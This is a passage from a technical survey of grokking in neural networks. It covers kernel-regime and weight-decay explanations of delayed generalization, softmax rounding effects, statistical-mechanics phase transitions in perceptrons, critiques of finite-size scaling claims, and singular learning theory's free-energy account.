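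Kumar and colleagues also tested the proposed cause by varying it. Multiplying a network's output by a large constant lets it fit the data with tiny changes in the weights, so the features stay nearly fixed for longer. A small constant has the opposite effect. They adjusted the step size to keep the early training speed the same. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, the delay shrank smoothly as the constant fell, and at 0.15 it was barely visible. Lowering the constant also removed grokking from an image classifier that Liu and colleagues had made to grok with unusually large starting weights, even though those weights stayed as large as before. On this account, large starting weights cause delay because they keep the network in the kernel regime. *Position* (2025), which also treats grokking as the result of a poor starting point, lists other ways out of that regime,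 such as scaling up the targets or scaling down the inputs.

In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues changed only the labels. Possible label patterns can be ranked by how easily the starting kernel fits them. With the top-ranked pattern, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th, the network grokked, and with the 100th, it never generalized. This comparison includes runs without grokking, which Oneto and colleagues' papers lack, and it shows that the delay depends on how well the starting features match the task. In the squared-sum task, though, networks with worse starting features finished with lower test error, because they had to learn better ones.

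In some of these runs, the weight norm rose as the network grokked, even without weight decay. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal relation between weight norm and delayed generalization as unclear. A plausible reason, given the interventions on output scale, is that the norm is only one of several things that determine how long the features stay fixed.

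Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this account gives no sharp formula for the training time, or the number of examples, at which a network goes from memorizing to generalizing.

### A clock set by weight decay

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, derive such a time for networks that start with large weights and train with small weight decay. They consider networks for which multiplying all weights by s multiplies the output by s^L, where L is typically the number of layers. If the weights are very large, even a slight turn in their overall direction changes the output a lot. The network can therefore fit its training data while the direction, and with it the features, stays almost the same. Weight decay meanwhile shrinks the weights. If they start at α times a standard size, after time t they are down to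 about αe^(−λt) times that size. They are back to the standard size at

t = (1/λ) ln α

From about this point, small changes in the direction of the weights are no longer enough to fit the data, so the features have to change. With α = 100 and weight decay λ = 0.001, this point comes after about 4,600 units of time. Halving λ doubles that time, and so does squaring α.

Lyu and colleagues prove that the change is short compared with the wait before it. As α grows, a network at 99% of this time still classifies new inputs as the best kernel classifier would. At some moment before 101%, the direction of its weights nearly satisfies the standard conditions for the smallest weights that separate the classes by a fixed margin. (Any other fixed percentage could replace the 1%.) They acknowledge that weights can satisfy those conditions without being the smallest, and that the theorem requires smooth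 units, which excludes ReLU networks. In their experiments on addition modulo 97, however, larger starting weights and weaker weight decay both delayed the jump in a ReLU network, as the formula suggests.

Other results give similar timescales. Notsawo and colleagues prove that the delay is proportional to 1/(step size × penalty strength) for a broad class of penalties, provided that the penalty favors solutions that generalize. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), Boursier and colleagues analyze training that quickly approaches the kernel solution, then drifts slowly among solutions that fit the data. According to Gning and Dohmatob, the drift takes time proportional to 1/λ.

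In these theories, weaker weight decay lengthens the plateau, but in Gning and Dohmatob's model it shortens it slightly. Both results can hold because the slow process has a different cause in each case. The remaining training error drives it in Gning and Dohmatob's model, and weight decay slows it, whereas in Lyu and colleagues' networks the training error is already negligible and weight decay drives the process. An experimenter can therefore test which cause is at work by varying the weight decay and checking whether the plateau gets longer or shorter.

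### Where the older theory enters

Predicting when the change happens leaves open whether the late solution generalizes better than the early one, a question Lyu and colleagues address with classical tools. In one case, each example has 100,000 inputs, each +1 or −1, and only three of them affect the label. Early training favors classifiers that spread their weight over many inputs, while late training favors those that concentrate it on a few. Bounds based on Rademacher complexity put the number of examples needed on the order of k² ln d for the late solution and kd for the early one, where k is the number of relevant inputs and d is the total number of inputs. Ignoring constants, that is about 100 examples for the late solution and 300,000 for the early one. Lyu and colleagues trained a network on 256 examples. It fitted them quickly, failed on new data for a long time, and then reached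 100% test accuracy.

The older theory proves half of this explanation, that few examples are enough for the late solution. The other half, that 256 examples are too few for the early solution, comes from the experiment. The theory doesn't prove it, because 300,000 is only an upper limit on the number of examples the early solution needs.

Lyu and colleagues also reversed the effect by choosing data that suit the early phase. They drew 32 training points from two groups separated by a wide gap, in a direction that involves many coordinates. The network soon reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data, but much later its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which they call "misgrokking". The late phase of training is therefore not inherently better, and anyone claiming that late solutions are simpler or more stable would have to specify for which data.

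In *Why Do You Grok?* (2024), Mohamadi and colleagues ask whether the early phase fails on modular addition by accident or because of the task. Part of the answer is visible without much mathematics. Suppose a very wide network with random starting weights receives each number as a separate symbol. Its starting kernel then treats two pairs of numbers as similar only insofar as they share the first number or the second. No training example shares both numbers with an unseen pair (a, b). The kernel's score for any possible answer is therefore one term that depends on a plus another that depends on b. But the waves that Nanda and colleagues found require products, because

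cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The starting features can't supply such products for unseen pairs.

Mohamadi and colleagues prove results about both the early and late phases of training on modular addition. According to Gning and Dohmatob's summary, they prove limits on what kernel predictors can do on this task and show that networks with quadratic units generalize if their weights are suitably bounded. Both results are sample-complexity arguments, a long-standing part of learning theory, about how much of the addition table a learner has to see. They explain how a training set can be too small for generalization in the early phase but large enough in the late one. Explaining the time between the two phases requires an analysis of training.

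### Enough examples, too few steps

Computational learning theory offers a reason, missing from these arguments, why finding a feature may take a long time even when the data are sufficient to identify it. In the sparse parity example from the beginning, where the label is the product of three values out of 40, a few dozen examples are enough to identify the right triple. If the label were the product of six values instead, the number of candidates would rise from 9,880 to 3,838,380. Identifying the right one would take about 22 bits of information instead of about 13, so less than twice as much data would be enough, but searching through the candidates would take almost 400 times as long.

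Parity is hard to search because a guess with two of the three positions right does no better than one with none right. Theorists capture this with the statistical query model, in which a learner never sees individual examples and can ask only for approximate averages over the data. Gradient descent learns in roughly this way, since a gradient is an average. In this model, any learner needs a number of queries that grows roughly like n^k to find k relevant positions out of n. A method that uses individual examples can avoid this barrier if the labels are error-free, by treating each example as a linear equation and solving for the positions directly.

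Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained a variety of neural networks on sparse parity. The networks learned it, and their training curves changed abruptly. On small problems, the change came after about n^O(k) steps (n raised to a power proportional to k), close to the theoretical minimum. Barak and colleagues' analysis shows that the average gradient is slightly different at the relevant positions than at the others, and that training amplifies this difference step by step while loss and error stay flat. This rules out the possibility that the networks wandered at random until they found the answer, which would take a similar time.

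The network hasn't yet fitted its training data during these plateaus, so they aren't cases of grokking. But they show that a long plateau can come from the difficulty of finding a feature, without a kernel phase or shrinking weights. Statistical queries date from the 1990s, so existing theory, defined broadly, includes this explanation. However, the theory gives the minimum work needed for the hardest tasks of a type and doesn't provide a comparable estimate for modular addition.

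### Delays without a network, and delays from rounding

In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) produced grokking on modular arithmetic without a neural network, which rules out explanations that require one. They used recursive feature machines. In each round, the machine fits a kernel model to the training data, then averages the products of the model's gradients to measure which combinations of inputs the model is most sensitive to. It gives those combinations more influence in the next round. When the machine generalized, the matrix of these sensitivities contained blocks in which each row repeats the row above it, shifted by one place. The shift reflects the way modular addition wraps around.

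Delayed generalization therefore doesn't require layers of weights or gradient descent on them. Lyu and colleagues' account of the delay's timing may be right for the networks it covers, but it can't be the general cause. Kumar and colleagues' idea fits better, since these machines also start with features that suit the task badly and improve them round by round. But their kernel changes between rounds, so whether a model's features change matters more than whether it uses a kernel.

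The other finding concerns computer arithmetic. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto et al., 2025) studies the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. Once a network classifies its training data correctly, it can lower the loss further just by making all its scores larger. Suppose the right answer's score is 17 higher than every other score. The softmax then adds numbers of about e^(−17), or 0.00000004, to 1, and in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic each such sum rounds to exactly 1. The computed loss and gradient for that example are both zero, so the network learns nothing more from it.

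Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. When they prevented it, networks generalized on all the common grokking tasks without any regularization. More precise arithmetic helped for a while, until the scores became too large for that precision as well. A modified softmax that avoids the rounding problem worked better, and the weight norm didn't show the rapid fall often associated with grokking.

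Rounding may also explain some earlier results. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without regularization, and the unregularized networks of DeMoss and colleagues never generalized. Regularization keeps scores small as well as pushing networks toward simpler solutions, so these networks may have stalled because of rounding rather than because they lacked that push. Theories that assume exact arithmetic can't account for this effect. Lyu and colleagues, for instance, report that training without weight decay eventually generalizes perfectly, though less sharply.

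The optimizer can also affect the delay. Acharya and Dhakal (2026), in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, trained networks on addition modulo P using AdamW, a common method that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. The delay was longest at P = 41 and disappeared from P = 67 upward, and it also depended on a small constant that AdamW uses to avoid dividing by zero. They argue that the network can't settle into the general solution until its gradients have fluctuated enough to make AdamW take smaller steps. They also claim that generalization requires this kind of optimizer, which is too strong, because Kumar and colleagues obtained grokking with plain gradient descent at P = 23, as did Lyu and colleagues at P = 97. Acharya and Dhakal also used all the training data at every step, which removes the sampling noise that their equations would most naturally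 describe. Their measurements still suggest that a formula for the delay in one training setup may not apply to another.

### The case for a mechanics of learning

The theories in this section all follow training over time, often in simplified models or extreme limits, and calculate typical behavior rather than worst-case bounds. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that this kind of work is growing into a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. They compare it with mechanics in physics, which derives motion from forces. In deep learning, gradients play the part of forces, and researchers can record every weight at every step. In their view, the equations are fully known, but their complexity is an obstacle.

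As evidence, they point to solvable models, informative limits such as the kernel regime, and simple empirical laws that hold across many systems. They want the finished theory to start from first principles, make numerical predictions that experiments can check, and be useful, for instance by reducing the trial and error in choosing training settings.

Simon and colleagues credit statistical and computational learning theory with "clean end-to-end guarantees" for simple systems, but write that neural networks learn and generalize better than those approaches can guarantee or explain. They view the statistical physics of learning more favorably, calling its theories of average behavior in simple models satisfying. Their own program, learning mechanics, has more in common with statistical physics than with generalization bounds, so someone who counts the statistical physics of learning as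 existing theory could accept nearly all of the program and still say that it extends an old theory.

Theories of grokking aim to predict the delay numerically, but they are at an early stage. Gning and Dohmatob predict delays accurately in a model they designed for the purpose. Lyu and colleagues' formula gives the right direction of change in a ReLU network that their theorem doesn't cover. Kumar and colleagues can shorten or lengthen the delay in a real transformer but can't calculate it. None of them uses the settings of Power and colleagues' division run to derive that accuracy should begin to rise near step 100,000.

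Even a mature learning mechanics might not explain how long the plateau lasts. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail in many small or handcrafted cases, which they accept in exchange for a simple account of realistic networks. Most of the evidence on grokking comes from small networks trained on handcrafted tasks.

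## Are these jumps phase transitions in the physicist's sense?

Papers on grokking often call it a phase transition, sometimes only because the test curve is steep. Physicists use the term more strictly. They first choose an order parameter, a number that takes clearly different values in the two states they want to tell apart, such as density for water and steam. Then they vary a control parameter, such as temperature, and measure how the order parameter changes.

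In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps. At the threshold, the two states are equally favorable and can exist side by side, like water and steam in a boiling kettle. Near the threshold, the less favorable state can persist for a long time, which physicists call metastability. Very pure water, for example, can stay liquid well below its freezing point. In a continuous transition, the order parameter changes without a jump, but its slope or the size of its fluctuations becomes infinite at the threshold.

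Strictly speaking, neither kind of transition can happen in a finite system, because a finite sum of smooth contributions is smooth. True transitions exist only in the limit of infinite size, so experimenters rely on finite-size scaling. They repeat a measurement at several sizes and check whether the change sharpens as a true transition requires. If the change stays equally broad as the system grows, physicists call it a crossover. A crossover can also look very steep, so a curve from networks of a single size isn't enough to distinguish it from a transition.

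### Sudden learning in a perceptron

Physicists applied these ideas to learning long before anyone reported grokking. They took the number of weights as the size of the system and the number of training examples per weight as the control parameter. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, treated training as a random process with a temperature T. After long training, the weights follow a Gibbs distribution, in which each setting of the weights has a probability proportional to exp(−E/T), where E is its total training error. A high temperature spreads the probability over many settings, while a temperature near zero concentrates it on those that fit the training data best. Averaging over this distribution and over possible training sets gives the typical error on new data.

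The same three physicists had already found that sudden learning depends on the kind of weights. In *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, 1990), the error of perceptrons with discrete weights could drop discontinuously to zero as the number of examples grew. With continuous weights and a smooth training error, the perceptrons' error declined gradually, in inverse proportion to the number of examples. Their 1991 paper *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* describes another discrete model, which jumps from poor to good generalization at low temperature.

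Seung and Tishby then worked with the learning theorists Haussler and Kearns to make part of this rigorous in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* (1994, journal version 1996). If the class contains the right answer, bounds based on VC dimension limit the error to roughly d/m, where d is the VC dimension and m is the number of examples, so the bound falls without jumps as m grows.

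Their main example is a perceptron with N weights, each either +1 or −1. It multiplies each of N input values by its weight and outputs the sign of the sum. One such perceptron, the target, provides the correct labels. The inputs come from a distribution that favors no direction. The learner may return any of the 2^N possible perceptrons that fits all the training examples.

A candidate's error rate e depends only on how many of its weights have the wrong sign. If that number is k, then

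k/N = (1 − cos(πe))/2

There are about exp(N·H(k/N)) candidates with k wrong signs, where H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) is the binary entropy. Most candidates have about half their signs wrong and do no better than chance. A candidate with error e gets all m training examples right with probability (1 − e)^m. If there are a examples per weight, so that m = aN, the expected number of candidates with error e that survive training is about

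exp(N[H((1 − cos(πe))/2) + a ln(1 − e)])

The first term in the brackets reflects how many candidates have this error, and the second reflects how fast the examples eliminate them. The expected number of survivors grows exponentially with N if the sum is positive and shrinks toward zero if it is negative. So for very large N, no candidate that fits the data has an error above the largest e at which the sum reaches zero.

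| Examples per weight | Limit on error, counting candidates by their error | Limit on error, treating all candidates alike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 1.4 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 1.44 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 1.45 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0.21 |

At about 1.448 examples per weight, the sum just touches zero at an error of about 0.25. With any more examples, it is negative at every error above zero, so the limit drops from 0.25 to zero. The worst surviving candidate goes from having the wrong sign on about 15% of its weights to having no wrong signs.

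The last column shows the classical version of the argument, which multiplies the total number of candidates by the probability that a candidate just over the limit survives. This treats the many bad candidates as if they were as hard to eliminate as the few good ones. The resulting limit, 1 − 2^(−1/a), falls smoothly. For a perceptron with 1,000 weights, ruling out a candidate with a single wrong sign takes about 34,000 examples under the classical argument, whereas the sharper count puts the threshold at about 1,450. In general, the number of examples grows like N^1.5 in the classical argument and like N in the sharper one.

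The formula also shows that a change becomes sharper as the number of weights grows. With 100 weights, going from 1.4 to 1.5 examples per weight lowers the expected number of survivors with an error near 0.25 from about 4 to about 0.2. With 1,000 weights, the same step lowers it from about a million to less than one millionth (ignoring factors that change more slowly with N).

All this concerns a bound, and Haussler and colleagues warn that a bound can drop suddenly even when the true error doesn't. There is separate evidence that this perceptron's true error does jump. Physicists had calculated its typical behavior with the replica method, which averages over training sets by using several copies of the system and then letting the number of copies go to zero. For a learner that picks a surviving candidate at random, the calculation puts the jump to zero error at 1.245 examples per weight.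 Nobody had rigorously justified the method's swapping of two limits, but exhaustive computer searches with up to 32 weights agreed with the calculation.

The bound gives a higher threshold because it uses the average number of wrong candidates that survive. A few unlucky training sets leave huge numbers of them, often similar ones that survive together, which raises the average even when a typical training set leaves almost none. So between 1.245 and 1.448 examples per weight, the bound still allows large errors that a typical run would no longer show.

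### What makes the jump disappear

In another case from the same paper, a jump can depend on the target alone. The learner has to find a rule of the form "answer yes if all of these inputs are on", for some subset of N inputs that are on or off at random. If the right answer is always yes, each example eliminates every input that is off in it, because a rule requiring that input would have answered no. With 1,024 inputs, about 32 remain after 5 examples, and a rule that requires all 32 is almost always wrong. After 15 examples, the chance that even one input remains is about 3%. The worst surviving rule therefore goes from almost always wrong to perfect at around 10 examples, which is log₂ N. If the right answer is always no, the limit on the error falls gradually, although the candidate rules and the input distribution are the same.

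The jump is also sensitive to small imperfections. Haussler and colleagues changed the perceptron problem so that no available candidate was exactly right. Their bound no longer jumped when the best candidate's error was above about 1.2%, or about 2% in a version with noisy inputs. These are again results about bounds, and the physicists' simpler approximations are also less reliable here. Seung and colleagues found that the approximations generally fail to predict the shape of the learning curve when the network can't represent the rule exactly.

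Modular addition meets the condition that an exact rule exists and the network can represent it. But the networks that grok have continuous weights, and the early perceptron results predict gradual learning for continuous weights. If grokking is a phase transition, its mechanism must be something other than the elimination of candidates with discrete weights.

### Was this a new theory?

Learning theorists had been asking whether anyone could make the physicists' approach rigorous and whether it gave results that VC theory did not. Haussler and colleagues answer yes to both for finite sets of candidates, excluding replica calculations. Their results don't contradict VC theory, which only sets an upper limit that the sudden curves stay below.

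The proof uses a method familiar to learning theorists. It adds up the probabilities that individual wrong candidates survive, which is also the central step in Wilson's description-length bound. If every perceptron in the example has an N-bit description, that bound treats them all alike and can't jump as examples accumulate. The proof gets a sharper result by sorting the candidates by true error before adding up the probabilities, and by letting the numbers of weights and examples grow together at a fixed ratio.

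This sharper result depends on sorting candidates by true error, which requires knowing the distribution of the inputs and often the target too. VC bounds require neither, so they hold for every distribution. Haussler and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is "descriptive rather than prescriptive" and that applying it to real problems may be difficult. They also knew of no natural infinite class of functions whose learning curve was not a power law, and they treated infinite classes only by reducing them to finite ones.

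Other learning theorists were modifying VC theory at the time. In *Examples of learning curves from a modified VC-formalism* (1995), Kowalczyk, Szymanski and colleagues solved two small models, a two-dimensional perceptron and a one-dimensional higher-order neuron, and compared the resulting curves with the true ones. Their version of the theory could generate a variety of learning curves, including some with "phase transitions". Kowalczyk and Ferra then studied networks with a hidden layer of threshold units, for a particular class of input distributions. The VC-dimension bound was still 1 when the true error was already falling in inverse proportion to the number of examples, but bounds calculated from the density of error patterns followed the true curve.

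By the mid-1990s, researchers had derived bounds on generalization that jump. VC dimension cannot produce these jumps. The sharper theory that does produce them counts as "existing statistical learning theory" if that name covers bounds that assume a known input distribution. The proof methods are a reason to include such bounds, although the results are much less general than what most people mean by VC theory.

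The question came up again when deep networks seemed to defy the usual bounds. Martin and Mahoney, in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (2017), urged researchers to return to statistical mechanics. The older papers they cite include one on a first-order transition to perfect generalization and one titled "Memorization without generalization in a multilayered neural network". So a literature on memorization and generalization, the two states that grokking connects, already existed five years before the first report of grokking.

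### Three claims about grokking

Three papers make more specific claims about grokking as a transition, but they use the same vocabulary for quite different measurements. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel's *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) derives a transition mathematically in two simplified models. Bi, Zhang and colleagues' *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) looks for one in trained transformers. Wang, whose complaint about standard learning theory appeared at the start, claims to have found a "dimensional" transition in the gradients.

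| Paper | Size of the system | What varies at a given size | What the order parameter measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rubin and colleagues | Inputs, hidden units and data, scaled up together | Noise, number of examples or number of hidden units | How closely a hidden unit matches the target |
| Bi and colleagues | The prime p in addition modulo p | Share of the table used for training | How far a few directions dominate the network's representation |
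| Wang | Number of weights | Training time | How the largest cascade of gradient changes grows with size |

### A transition at equilibrium

Rubin and colleagues train networks by gradient descent with weight decay and added noise until the statistics of the weights stop changing. The weights then follow a known probability distribution, as in the 1992 theory, and the theory describes that final state.

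In the first model, the target depends on a single weighted sum z of the inputs. It is z plus a small multiple of z³ − 3z, so it has an easy linear part and a harder cubic part. The order parameter Φ is the overlap between one hidden unit's incoming weights and the weights that define z. With d inputs, its probability has the form

P(Φ) ∝ exp(−d·S(Φ))

where S is a curve that doesn't grow with d. The hidden unit is most likely to be near the lowest point of S. If S has two valleys, and one is higher by 0.01, a unit in a network with 100 inputs is about 2.7 times less likely to be at its bottom. With 10,000 inputs, it is e^100 times less likely. So when a change in the data or the noise makes the second valley the lower one, large networks switch abruptly.

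At first there is only one valley that matters, at zero overlap. The network can learn the linear part of the target there, but not the cubic part. The theory predicts that new valleys become equally low, at overlaps of about +1 and −1, when the quantity

u = n²s² / (σ⁴dN)

reaches about 30.2. Here n is the number of examples, N the number of hidden units, σ² the strength of the noise and s² a constant that sets the size of the output weights. Doubling the data has the same effect on u as halving σ². Past this point some hidden units align with the target while others stay near zero. Rubin and colleagues compare the aligned units to droplets forming in vapor. As more units align, the remaining error shrinks, which weakens the pull on the others, so the mixture can persist over a range of conditions. With still more data, all the units align.

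They tested this on ensembles of 200 networks at several scales, the smallest with 150 inputs, 700 hidden units and 3,000 examples. The networks began to learn the cubic part near a noise level of σ² = 0.18, and this change grew sharper as the scale increased. For the smallest network's settings, the formula gives u = 30.2 at σ² = 0.18. The experiment could have contradicted this numerical prediction, and physicists use finite-size scaling to look for this kind of sharpening. According to Rubin and colleagues, a network with fixed features would need about half a million examples to learn the cubic part, so the new features also greatly reduce the data needed.

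However, the calculation replaces sums over the training examples with averages over the whole input distribution, which Rubin and colleagues say "washes out the generalization phenomena" of grokking. The theory therefore describes a jump in what the network has learned, but not the gap between training and test performance that makes a jump count as grokking. They report that the same feature learning occurs with finite datasets, where a gap does appear.

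The same problem is clearer in the second model, addition modulo a prime P, because the training set is the entire addition table, which leaves no unseen entries to generalize to. For P = 401, the theory predicts a mixed state as the noise σ² falls from about 0.227 to 0.175, and the network's average error shrinks by 30% over that range. That is a marked drop in the trained network's final error over a narrow range of noise, but it is far from the rise from chance to near-perfect accuracy that Power and colleagues observed during training. Rubin and colleagues also used an unusual form of weight decay to keep the mathematics simple, though they report qualitatively similar results with a more natural one.

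### Looking for a transition in trained transformers

Bi and colleagues object to the habit of declaring a phase transition after fitting a curve to a single run. They set out a series of tests for addition modulo p, each of which could have failed. They keep the network the same, treat p as the size of the system, and vary the share of the addition table used for training at each p.

To get an order parameter, they look at the network's internal representations of unseen sums and ask how much of the variation lies along a few directions:

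m = ln(variation in the five leading directions / variation in all the others)

The value of m is 0 when the five leading directions account for half of the variation, and about 2.9 when they account for 95%. Bi and colleagues argue that test accuracy can't serve as an order parameter because it doesn't reveal this internal structure. That seems too strict, because in the perceptron example the error rate exactly determines the overlap with the target, so the two carry the same information.

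The first set of runs used 13 primes from 53 to 251, ten training shares and 50 random seeds for each combination. A second set used six primes up to 397 and eleven closely spaced shares between 36% and 46%. The change in m became steeper as p grew, which is the first requirement for a phase transition.

The next test uses a ratio introduced by the physicist Kurt Binder:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

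where the angle brackets mean an average over seeds. Near a true transition, the curves of U for different sizes should all cross at the same value of the control parameter. Bi and colleagues found crossings around a training share of 39% in the first set and 41.8% in the second. The crossings in the second set were closer together, with a spread of 1.9 percentage points against 5.7. But the shift between the two estimates is larger than the spread in the second, so the location of the boundary is less certain than the tight cluster suggests. They also selected the main group of crossings, since some pairs of curves cross more than once.

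In a further test, Bi and colleagues measured how much m varied between seeds and checked whether the peak of this variation keeps growing with p, as a power law, or levels off. The power law fitted better in both sets of runs, and they conclude that the evidence is strongly against a smooth crossover.

This is the weakest step because of how Bi and colleagues define the quantity. Physicists multiply the variance of the order parameter by the size of the system, but Bi and colleagues multiply it by the number of seeds, which is 50 at every size. Suppose that half the runs have m = 1 and the other half have m = 3, whatever the value of p. The variance is then 1 at every size. The physicists' quantity would grow with the system, which is typical of a first-order transition, but the quantity in this test would stay level and count as evidence for a crossover. Conversely, because m has no upper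 limit, the variance between successful and unsuccessful runs can grow without any transition if successful networks have more concentrated representations for larger primes. The better fit of the power law is therefore weaker evidence of a transition than it would be in a magnet. Bi and colleagues describe their quantity as an operational measure and note that they tested only one simple alternative to the power law.

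It remains unclear which kind of transition this would be. The first set of runs suggested a continuous one. In the second set, U became negative for the two largest primes, which in physics can be a sign of a first-order transition. But the runs near the threshold would then be expected to fall into two groups, and their values of m formed a single cluster.

Another complication is that some runs just below the apparent boundary may simply have needed more steps, since Power and colleagues found that a slightly smaller training set can greatly lengthen the delay. Every run lasted at most 40,000 steps of 512 examples. With 40% of the table, the network therefore sees each training example up to about 18,000 times when p is 53, but only about 325 times when p is 397. Bi and colleagues average m over each run's last 40 measurements to capture its final state, but m can be just as steady in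 the middle of a long plateau.

### A transition in the gradients

Wang is the only one of the three to follow the change over training time. The method borrows from models of earthquakes and sandpiles, in which a small disturbance sometimes sets off a large avalanche. At each step, the largest 10% of the gradient values pass part of their size to neighboring weights, which may push those weights' gradients over the threshold too. A random graph unrelated to the network's layers determines which weights are neighbors. A cascade's size is the number of updates in it.

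The largest cascade in a network with N weights grows like N^D, and Wang calls D the effective dimension. Over eight network sizes from 81 to 2,001 weights, D was about 0.90 before the jump in accuracy and 1.20 after it. This means that from the smallest network to the largest, the largest cascade grows about 18-fold before the jump and 47-fold after it. Artificial gradients made of independent random numbers gave a D of about 1, so the networks' gradients are correlated in a way that changes around the jump.

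The two values of D clearly differ, but the usual evidence for a phase transition is a change that gets sharper as the system grows. This can't be checked for D, because calculating it requires comparing networks of different sizes. D also rises gradually during training. The experiment shows that gradients scale differently before and after the network learns the task, which could also happen in a smooth crossover.

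The task, XOR, is an even greater limitation. It leaves no unseen inputs to test on, so the jump is in training accuracy, from a network that hasn't learned the task to one that has. Wang considers this an advantage because it isolates the change in the gradients from other effects. The evidence on grokking itself comes from the companion study, on addition modulo 59, where Wang reports the same change in D, along with runs that never grokked. Another worry is that the cascades in the main experiment alter the gradients used for training. In the companion study, according to Wang, D crosses 1 in the same way when the cascades are only measured and training proceeds normally.

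### From the number of examples to training time

Most of the stronger results in this section concern the number of examples or the level of noise, not training time. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* extends one of them to training time when it describes Rubin and colleagues' result as two solutions that exchange stability as "regularization strength or training time increases". Training time isn't a variable in that theory, which describes networks only after training has settled.

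Rubin and colleagues write that networks often behave similarly as a function of training time and of dataset size, and they mention training that uses each example only once. In that case, more steps do mean more data. In grokking, however, the network trains on the same examples thousands of times, and the jump comes without any new information about the task.

The perceptron with weights of +1 and −1 shows how different the two questions are. Far above the threshold of 1.448 examples per weight, only the target fits the training data, so a perceptron that reaches perfect training accuracy reaches perfect test accuracy at the same time, with no plateau between them. Below 1.245 examples per weight, many wrong candidates also fit the data, but nothing in the data favors the target over them. This example doesn't meet the conditions for grokking, which requires the network to fit the data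 with a wrong solution and something other than the data, such as weight decay, to then favor a better one.

The threshold also doesn't determine how long learning takes. The theorem applies to any candidate that fits the data, and finding one among 2^N may take a very long search. Sompolinsky and colleagues found that for intermediate numbers of examples, perfect generalization coexists with a metastable state resembling a spin glass, a disordered magnet that can get stuck in many different arrangements. A learner could stay in that state long after the better solution has become more favorable, just as supercooled water stays liquid below its freezing point.

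This suggests a picture of grokking in which the memorized solution is metastable and the network eventually escapes from it. If the escape depends on random fluctuations, its timing should vary widely between otherwise identical runs. If the barrier also grows with the size of the system, the typical wait should grow steeply with size. But Nanda and colleagues' networks used all the training data at every step, so they had no sampling noise to carry them over a barrier, and all five still grokked. Their delay fits better with the slow drift that the dynamical theories describe, in which the network moves steadily without crossing a barrier.

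A transition in the amount of data could still explain why grokking stops happening when the training set is too small. If a given share of the table doesn't favor the general solution, the network should not reach that solution and stay there, however long it trains. Testing this would require training the runs just below the apparent boundary for much longer to see whether the boundary moves.

Testing whether the jump over training time is itself a phase transition requires a separate measurement. One would train networks of increasing size, record how long each takes to go from, say, 10% to 90% test accuracy, and divide that time by the length of the preceding plateau. As size grows, this ratio should shrink toward zero if the jump is a true transition, or level off above zero if it is a crossover. Bi and colleagues recorded their runs every 25 steps for up to 19 combinations of prime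 and experiment, so data of this kind already exist, but their analysis uses only the end of each run.

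## Does singular learning theory supply what the older theory lacks?

Singular learning theory describes Bayesian learners. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all possible settings of the weights, rather than choosing one, and revises it as examples come in. Sumio Watanabe, who set out the theory in a 2009 book, derived a formula for how this probability divides among competing solutions. The formula implies that the learner can switch suddenly from one solution to another as the number of examples grows, even if each new example is much like the last.

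### Why counting weights overstates complexity

Statisticians call a model regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and every small change in the parameters shifts the predictions roughly in proportion. Neural networks fail both conditions, which makes them singular models. If we double the weights going into a ReLU unit and halve those coming out, the network computes the same function. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the function.

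A solution with this kind of freedom takes less information to specify than its number of weights suggests, just as specifying a region takes less information than specifying a point in a PAC-Bayes bound. The learning coefficient, c, measures how much less. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds the solution's by at most ε shrinks roughly like ε^c.

Suppose ε shrinks to a hundredth of its former size. If the loss grows with the square of the error in some weight, the allowed range for that weight shrinks to a tenth, which is 0.01^(1/2). If the loss grows with the fourth power, the range shrinks only to about a third, which is 0.01^(1/4). If the weight has no effect on the loss, its range doesn't shrink at all. These three kinds of weight therefore contribute 1/2, 1/4 and 0 to c. A regular model with d weights has c = d/2, and a singular one can have a much smaller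 c.

The coefficient does not measure how sharply the loss curves. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* that a weight contributes 1/2 whether the loss is w² or 100w². Wilson's effective dimensionality, by contrast, depends on the size of the curvature.

### How the posterior switches

After n examples, the posterior probability of a weight setting is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL), where L is its average loss per example. To get the probability of a whole region around a solution, we add up the settings in it. Those whose loss is more than about 1/n above the region's best contribute little. The rest fill a volume of about (1/n)^c, so the total is about e^(−nL) · n^(−c). Its negative logarithm is the free energy:

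F ≈ nL + c ln n

The posterior concentrates on the region with the lowest free energy. In a regular model with d parameters and n samples, the second term of the free energy is (d/2) ln n, so each parameter adds (1/2) ln n. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes Watanabe's theorem as the replacement for this rule in singular models.

A complex solution might have a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one's and a learning coefficient 10 higher. In that case, the theory predicts a switch from the simple solution to the complex one once 0.01n exceeds 10 ln n, at about n = 9,100 examples.

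| Examples | Gain from lower loss (0.01n) | Cost of complexity (10 ln n) | Posterior share of the complex solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 50.0 | 85.2 | Practically zero |
| 8,600 | 86.0 | 90.6 | 1% |
| 9,118 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 50% |
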